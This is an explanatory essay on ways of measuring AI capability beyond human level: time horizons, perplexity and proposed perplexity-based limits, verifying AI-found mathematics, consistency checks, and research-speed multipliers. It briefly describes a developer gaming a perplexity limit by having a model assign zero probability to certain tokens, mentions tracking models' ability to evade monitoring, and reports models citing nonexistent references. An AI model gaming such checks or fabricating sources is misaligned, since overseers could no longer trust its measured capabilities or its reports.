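Longer tasks are expensive to time. If three experts each spend a month on a task at $100 an hour, timing it costs about $50,000, and timing fifty such tasks costs $2.5 million. Researchers also have to choose the right people. *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that the human times for 170 of METR's tasks came from people who knew the field but not the particular task. An employee who knows a company's software might fix a bug in ten minutes that would take an equally good outsider two hours.

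To avoid timing people on every new benchmark, *BRIDGE* estimates task difficulty from AI results, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. New tasks then take much less work to add, but the conversion still requires people to complete some tasks of every length. Hours for tasks longer than these are extrapolated.

### Better than people at every length

A time horizon of two hours is far below human level, because people can complete projects that take months. A growing time horizon therefore mostly shows an AI catching up with people, whereas an Elo rating can keep rising after it passes the best person's.

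If people complete 70% of the projects they attempt, however long the projects are, and an AI system does better than that at every length, the system's success rate never falls to 50%, so its 50% time horizon is infinite. Steady doubling would never produce an infinite horizon, so AI can become this reliable only if its horizon grows faster than that at some point. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would take about nine years to grow from 110 minutes to the 80,000 hours of a 40-year career, and it would still be finite.

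The conclusion depends on how reliable people are. If people succeed at only 5% of their most ambitious ten-year projects, an AI that succeeds at 10% of them is better than people at these projects but still has a finite 50% horizon.

The scale can't separate systems whose horizons are infinite. An AI that completes 75% of tasks at every length and one that completes 99% both have an infinite 50% horizon. An 80% horizon would distinguish them, but it would not distinguish the second from a system that completes 99.9%. The scale also doesn't measure speed. Two systems that finish month-long tasks get the same credit, even if one needs a week and the other a minute.

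### Perplexity

Perplexity doesn't involve solving tasks at all. It measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads part of a text and gives each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, a probability. For "I really like chocolate", testers show the model the first three words and check what probability it gives "chocolate", as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. They do this for every token in a long text and average the results:

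log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Log-perplexity is also called loss, and developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

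In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that tracking this number is key to understanding progress in AI. He describes training as building a compressor, since good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent. A program can store a token in −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token the model considered 50% likely takes one bit, and one it considered 1% likely takes almost seven.

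Language models passed people on this measure long before anyone claimed to have built AGI. In 2022, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested people on the task in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* and found that even relatively small models consistently beat them. Perplexity has kept improving since then because the score isn't capped at human level. But people rarely need to guess the exact next word, so a model's lead at this task reveals little about whether it would run a laboratory or a company better than a person.

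Pachocki published results for OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text that was not in their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

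In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the results for 13 models on text from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one. The faster rate is based on only a few months of data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

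Log-perplexity also has a minimum above zero, because no model can predict everything, such as the name a programmer happens to choose for a file. Nobody knows what that minimum is. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only about 17% if it is 0.30.

### Using perplexity to limit AI

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested Pachocki's yardstick for setting the limits and called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,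 points out that they named no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for violations.

Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but a perplexity score can only show how far a model exceeds people at predicting text. A limit of 0.70 would be precise, but someone would still have to find out what a model at 0.70 can do. Pachocki recognized this problem, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

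A perplexity limit would account for much of the improvement in training methods, unlike a threshold for training computation such as the 10^26 operations in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)).

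### Anthropic's figures and objections

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, four days after Altman and Brockman's proposal. He published Anthropic's pretraining losses and offered to work on shared measures. The data go back to Claude 1 and include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scores much higher on Anthropic's capability index than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

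Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
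|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, yet scores 12 points below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. A limit based on loss that stopped GPT-4.5 would have allowed o3, which is more capable.

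Kaplan also warns that developers could change the number through their choice of training methods or test format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model could be very capable but assign zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would become infinite as soon as a Z appeared in the test, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but there may be subtler ones.

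Even honest developers can get different numbers for equally good predictions, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both consider "chocolate" 10% likely. The first treats it as one token, with a loss of 2.30. The second splits it into "choc", which it considers 10% likely, and "olate", which it considers certain to follow, so its average loss per token is 1.15. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic also each use their own code, and only the slopes of their curves are comparable. A shared test would help, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create one fairly easily.

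Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also keep looking for better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. If the limit were later lifted or broken, they could use all those improvements at once.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, ECI scores at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer exactly, because a limit would give developers a reason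 to put more effort into everything else.

Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none, though they would prefer to combine it with other measures. Kaplan also wants several measures. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

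## Scoring work that no person has done

Chess programs can earn ratings far above any person's because the rules of chess decide who won. Most work has no such rules for judging results. People who know the answers usually write a test's answer key, but nobody can write one for problems that nobody has solved. Experts can still read an AI's solution, but if they can't follow it, they may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one that looks convincing.

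### Hard to find, easy to check

Some problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, turned out to be one of them. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends all points very close to that point to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so no two points anywhere end up in the same place.

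In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, crediting Claude Fable with work that led to it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Terence Tao writes out the map. With the variables renamed x, y and z, its three output coordinates are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
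- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking the counterexample takes two steps:

1. Calculate the determinant, which combines the nine partial derivatives by multiplication and addition. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2.
2. Put the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) into the map. All three end up at (−1/4, 0, 0).

At the second of these points, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first output is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. The second output, −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8, and the third, 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, are both 0. Since the map sends three points to the same place, it has no inverse. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

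Finding the map was much harder. About 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to equal zero at once, far more than the map had coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it.

The check proves that the map works but doesn't explain why, which mathematicians worked out afterwards. Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear and a quadratic part, which is why the map sends three points to the same place.

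### Proofs that a computer can check

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, and a few lines of arithmetic can't check such a proof. A proof assistant such as Lean can, if someone writes the proof in a formal language. Its kernel, a small program, tests whether every step follows from the rules. For example, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed Alpöge's map with another proof assistant, Isabelle, on the day of the announcement.

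In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can do it. The proof came with a Lean certificate, so mathematicians knew the conjecture was true, but Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently nobody understood the proof yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

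A Lean certificate proves the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026; *Turing Agent*, 2026). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős about the "density" of a set of numbers. An AI agent disproved it under one meaning of density and proved it under another, while a third version remains open, and Lean can't be used to determine which version Erdős meant.

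Formal proofs can also be enormous. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had formalized. Not all of OpenAI's October results have Lean versions, and according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the release, the company warned that some of the results without them "could have issues".

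### Epoch AI's open problems

A solved problem shows that an AI can do something, but not how often it succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in August 2026. Harvey reports in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged at the time that attempts on other major problems had failed, but the company didn't disclose how many.

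A benchmark can score work that no person has done as a fraction of a list of problems fixed in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems proposed by working mathematicians. An editorial board rated the problems on a four-tier scale from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Each problem has its own program, called a verifier, to check solutions.

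One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Nobody knew whether one existed, but a computer can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page listed 50 problems at the end of July 2026. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI. Credit was harder to assign for another problem, about the symmetries of polynomial equations. A team of people solved it using AI, and one team member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI initially credited people alone in such cases, but in September it added a "human + AI" label.

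Epoch AI doesn't give models a percentage score on the collection. It removes each problem once someone solves it, and estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution its verifiers could confirm. A system could therefore solve every problem that has a confirmable solution and still leave a third of the list unsolved.

FrontierMath Erdős, a separate benchmark, does produce percentage scores. Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He judged that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and the checker rejects proofs that change the statement or add assumptions.

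Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude Fable models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved 5. By October 29, people and AI systems had together solved 17, many through OpenAI's October release (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Astra's 3% therefore doesn't estimate what all AI systems could do, because it covers only one model on a fixed budget.

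### UQ and the limits of AI graders

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a broader benchmark from 500 unanswered questions on the Stack Exchange websites. They started with about three million questions in fields from mathematics to science fiction, kept only those that were at least two years old and had plenty of views and votes, and then filtered these for quality and difficulty.

Answers to most of these questions are hard to check, so AI validators screened them before people did. The best model's answers passed the validators on 15% of the questions. Human reviewers then checked 91 of the 144 questions with a passing answer and found that the models had answered only 10 correctly. The models often cited references that didn't exist.

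The validators also did badly on hard questions with known answers. Only 40% of the answers that the most precise one accepted were correct, and different validators ranked different models first. These results are from 2025, and stronger models may grade better. But a grader that does well on questions with known answers may not do as well on questions that no person can answer.

An unanswered question isn't always beyond human ability. Someone who has read an obscure novel might immediately recognize it from a few plot details that stumped everyone else on the website.

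### Tests in the laboratory

An experiment can also replace the answer key. Suppose an AI designs a protein that is supposed to attach to part of a virus. A laboratory can make the protein, mix it with the target at different concentrations and measure how much of the target it binds. In the simplest case, the result follows this formula:

share of the target bound = c / (c + K)

Here c is the protein's concentration and K is the concentration at which it binds half the target, so a lower K means tighter binding. At a concentration of 1 unit, a protein with a K of 1 binds 50% of the target, and one with a K of 100 binds about 1%.

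The share that is bound can't exceed 100%, but K can keep falling after an AI's designs overtake the best human ones. Very tight binding is hard to measure because the molecules may take days to separate. The test also shows only that the protein binds under laboratory conditions, not that it works as a medicine.

### Consistency checks

Testers who can't confirm a model's answers can still check whether they contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for related questions whose correct answers must fit together in a known way. If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, testers can tell before the tournament is played that at least one forecast is wrong.

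"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Yet in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In 0.09%, or about 180 positions, they differed by more than 0.5. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced failures on the paper's various checks by only a factor of 3 to 6.6.

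Language models failed similar checks. GPT-4 sometimes predicted a worse sports record for a later year than for an earlier one, although a record can't get worse. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes.

One way to measure how serious a contradiction is would be to calculate how much money a bettor would lose by relying on it. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. A bettor who used those probabilities as prices would pay $1.10 for two bets that together always return exactly $1, and so would lose 10 cents whatever happened.

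But wrong answers can pass a consistency check. A program that rated every chess position as a draw would pass all of Fluri and colleagues' chess tests. The UQ validators later used another consistency check, in which a model guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the original question. This can catch an answer that addresses a different question, but an on-topic answer may pass even if it's wrong.

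### Why a list of solved problems is not yet a scale

If an AI solves a problem that many good mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, this is strong evidence that it performed above human level on that problem. But a list of such successes doesn't show how far above human level the AI is.

People judge an open problem's difficulty by how long others have failed to solve it, which can be misleading. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar methods. People had already solved some of them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but according to SiliconANGLE, it had only found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about.

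Even experts who choose problems carefully can misjudge whether a problem is notable. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that AI had solved a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian and a co-author had tried and failed to prove several times since 2019. A few months later, Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided the problem had never been notable enough to include.

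Problems can also be hard for people and AI to different degrees. Erdős called problem 1 on Bloom's list "perhaps my first serious problem", and it had been open since 1931. Astra disproved it in two of four attempts:

| Erdős problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
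| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. Success rates and costs like these could be the basis for a difficulty scale. A joint scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index could include such problems if enough models attempted them independently and some succeeded.

Another reason is that the problems aren't a fair sample, because people tend to choose ones that AI might solve and that are easy to check. Dan Romik, a mathematician who helped select Epoch AI's open problems, says in *About FrontierMath* that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have suited the benchmark, but a proof would not. AI developers can also try a long list of problems and announce only the successes. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes such results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported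 failures".

Each open problem also stops being a reliable test of discovery once someone publishes a solution, because later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI plans to compare those models only on problems that nobody had solved before their training data ended. But the easier problems will probably be solved first, so a stronger model could score lower on the harder ones that remain. Suppose one model solves 10 of the original 68 conjectures, and a stronger one later solves 5 of the 51 that were still open at the end of October. The score falls from 15% to 10%.

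Fresh problems would help, such as those in the First Proof project, which uses research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but never posted online. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that in the project's second round, expert referees gave at least one of four AI systems a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Using such problems gives a much better idea of how hard each one is for people, but only because people have already solved them all.

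Solving problems is only part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark doesn't test whether an AI can find a good question, which is often the harder part.

### Strategy and ethics

In strategy, results do eventually arrive, but usually too few to judge a system by. A chess program can play thousands of games from the same starting position, but a government can't rerun a war and a company can't rerun a product launch. If good advice raised the success rate of big decisions from 50% to 60%, it would take about 200 comparable decisions to detect the difference reliably. Simulations can supply more trials, but people have to decide how the simulated rivals behave, so a system could win by exploiting the designers' mistakes.

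Ethical judgments are even harder to score, because no experiment can settle whether a choice was right. An experiment can show that a policy saves lives, but not how many lives would justify a loss of freedom. Human judges disagree about such questions and may not be able to tell a better moral argument from a more persuasive one. Consistency checks can still expose contradictions, as they did with the bail decisions, but two consistent systems can give opposite advice.

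## Research-speed multipliers

Instead of judging an AI system's answers one by one, researchers can measure how much sooner results arrive with its help. The progress multiplier is the speed of research with AI divided by its speed if people worked without AI:

progress multiplier = progress per month with AI / progress per month without AI

At a multiplier of 5, a month of research with AI yields what people alone would achieve in five months. A multiplier below 1 means the AI is slowing people down. The formula sets no maximum, so the multiplier can keep rising long after AI systems surpass people at research, but it doesn't show when that happens. A tool that only catches typing errors in code could push it slightly above 1 without being able to do a researcher's work.

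### Tasks, algorithms and overall progress

Single tasks usually speed up the most. If an AI writes a program in six minutes that would take a person an hour, that task is ten times as fast. But people also use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher who gets a chart in a minute instead of an hour hasn't gained an hour's worth of progress if the chart was barely worth making. A survey that METR described in May 2026 therefore asked people separately how much speed and how much value AI adds.

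In algorithmic research, researchers look for methods that get better AI out of the same computing power. They also have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results, so coding ten times as fast speeds up their research by less than that.

AI progress depends on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each accounts for half of overall progress. If AI makes algorithmic research five times as fast while computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress is three times as fast, since (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

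### The milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company automates its own AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind it, estimates a multiplier for each of four milestones by comparing the speed of research with and without AI. The multipliers cover only algorithmic research, and neither group may use much more computing power than before. The people working without AI may still run experiments on AI models and generate training data with them, but they must choose and code the experiments themselves.

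| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Time people alone would need for one month's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding of the company's best engineer, 30 times as fast | 5 | 5 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best AI researcher, 30 times as fast | 25 | About 2 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best researcher's, 30 times as fast | 250 | About 21 years |
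| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task far better than the best person | 2,000 | About 167 years |

At the first three milestones, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has researchers. For the last two milestones, "far" means twice the gap between the best and the median person, similar to its meaning in the AI Futures Project's later definition of ASI.

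To turn multipliers into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI. Their median for the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher was 19 years. At a constant multiplier of 25, that much progress would take nine months, and at 250 it would take four weeks. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during this step, so their median forecast for it was 0.3 years, or a little under four months. The whole sequence, from superhuman coder to ASI, took about a year in their median forecast. Their estimates were very uncertain, with an 80% range for the last step, without AI, that ran from 2.4 years to a million years.

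### How the forecasters chose the numbers

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, then asked how a research team would use the extra speed. The team could devote all its computing power to the most urgent project, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they ruin a run. They guessed a range for each benefit, such as 1.5 to 3 for the first, and included a small penalty because copies of one AI share blind spots. Multiplying the ranges gave a multiplier of 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

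For the superhuman AI researcher, the same method gave 417. They thought this felt too high and relied on two other methods. One starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast:

1. Each researcher has only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought, which cuts the gain from 30 to about 7.
2. Having 30 times as many workers triples that.
3. Making every worker as good as the best one multiplies it by 2.5.
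4. Having less variety among the workers roughly halves it.

The result is about 26. The other method started from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies and gave 24 after similar adjustments. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25.

The two higher multipliers are based on a survey of eight acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It asked about research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The median answer implied that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the research taste of its best researcher instead of its median one. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best person by twice the gap between the best and median researchers. Since 3.25² is about 10, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The further factor of 8 for ASI is a guess.

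Each multiplier builds on the one before, so errors compound. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90% range for the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier was 8 to 139. Even if the later factors of 10 and 8 were exactly right, ASI's multiplier could be anywhere from 640 to about 11,000. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### The work that doesn't speed up

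Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work ten times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 9, the other 10 stay the same, and the project takes 19 days. It is therefore 100/19, or about 5.3, times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the total speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law, which engineers use to estimate how much faster a program will run if they speed up part of it, also applies to research projects. If an AI takes over 90 days of work in a 100-day project and does it instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can never be more than ten times as fast.

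| Share of work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if that share is 10 times as fast | If it is 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | None |

Incomplete coverage therefore limits the multiplier. An AI that does 99% of the work 100 times as fast speeds up research only about 50 times, because the last 1% still takes as long as before. Covering that last 1% at the same speed would roughly double the speed of research and remove the limit.

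The law also shows how much Kokotajlo and Lifland's first multiplier depends on researchers changing how they work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it 100 times as fast only about doubles the speed of research. To raise the multiplier from 2 to 5, the team has to use the faster coding to reduce the number or size of the experiments it needs.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply to the argument from Amdahl's law along these lines. Suppose a team spends 50 days choosing experiments and 50 days running them, and AI can speed up only the choosing. Amdahl's law then limits the project to twice its original speed. But if the AI chooses so well that the team needs only a fifth of the experiments, running them takes 10 days, and the project could be almost ten times as fast.

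This is a good reply, because the formula treats the list of work as fixed and better judgment can shorten the list, though by how much is unknown. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people. They base this on how much researchers differ in this skill and on seeing no sign of a limit near the top of the human range.

### Experiments and computing power

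Researchers who think faster still need computers to test their ideas. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes, the speed of software progress depends on both:

speed of software progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the amount of research labor and C is the computing power for experiments, both as multiples of their earlier levels. With the same computing power, ten times as much labor makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and 1,000 times as much makes it about 45 times as fast. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula puts no limit on the speedup from adding labor, because it assumes that extra thought can always make up for some of the missing experiments. Under Amdahl's law, if experiments took half of the original time and could not be shortened, 1,000 times as much labor would only almost double the speed.

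Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that fourfold faster labor would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. The formula gives 2.1 for software alone. An overall figure of 1.75 would be consistent with software accounting for about two-thirds of AI progress and growth in computing power for the rest.

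Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that computing power matters but doubt it matters as much as some critics think. They point out that AI companies pay their best researchers very large salaries, which would make little sense if progress depended mostly on computing power.

### Does a speed-up cause further speed-ups?

A higher multiplier helps researchers build better AI, which can raise the multiplier again, but further progress gets harder as the easiest ideas run out. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the balance between these effects with a number, r, which is how many times the value of the AI's labor doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1, even without more computing power.

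Their forecast implied an r of about 4. Tom Davidson estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Erdil and Barnett argued that r probably is, or soon would be, near or below 1 once the need for data and experiments is included. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the lower estimates give too little weight to AIs that can do entirely new things.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project revised the method and renamed the progress multiplier "AI R&D uplift". The new model includes the computing power for experiments, which the old one left out when forecasting the first superhuman coder. The old model also assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, without ideas getting harder to find. A bug exaggerated the help from AIs that came before the superhuman coder. With median settings, these and other changes moved the forecast for the superhuman coder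 from January 2027 to December 2031.

In the old model, each doubling of the multiplier after that milestone takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 8.4 and 5.9 months. Infinitely many doublings would take 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months in total, so some limit would have to stop them before then.

The new model uses how quickly AIs have moved through the human range on other measures to estimate how fast their research taste improves. In its median case, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last (12, 14.4, then 17.3 months), and the multiplier keeps rising but ever more slowly. The doublings still speed up in 38% of simulations, so the revision made an explosive outcome less likely but did not rule it out.

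### Anthropic's doubled pace

In 2026 METR studied research speed from inside an AI company, Anthropic, which could redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help its competitors go faster.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

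The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

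AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This claim is broader than METR's finding, which may not apply to messier work without clear answers.

A doubled pace also does not imply a progress multiplier of 2, because METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, not with what its current pace would be without AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. The multiplier for overall progress would then be 2/1.2, or about 1.7. It would be higher if AI was already helping during the earlier period, or if ideas have become so much harder to find that people alone could no longer keep up the old pace.

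METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration, which would reduce AI's share to less than half. But he also argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy this extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster. Without AI, it might have bought less, so AI may have indirectly caused part of the computing power's effect.

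*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must speed up the researchers themselves to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The estimate has three steps:

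1. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to supply the whole increase. Software progress must therefore be about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. If labor and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labor. The researchers must then be 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. After months of rapid progress, the easiest ideas are gone, so today's figure may be about 10.

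A multiplier of 10 means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. This is different from replacing each researcher with a team of ten, who would have to divide up the work and coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

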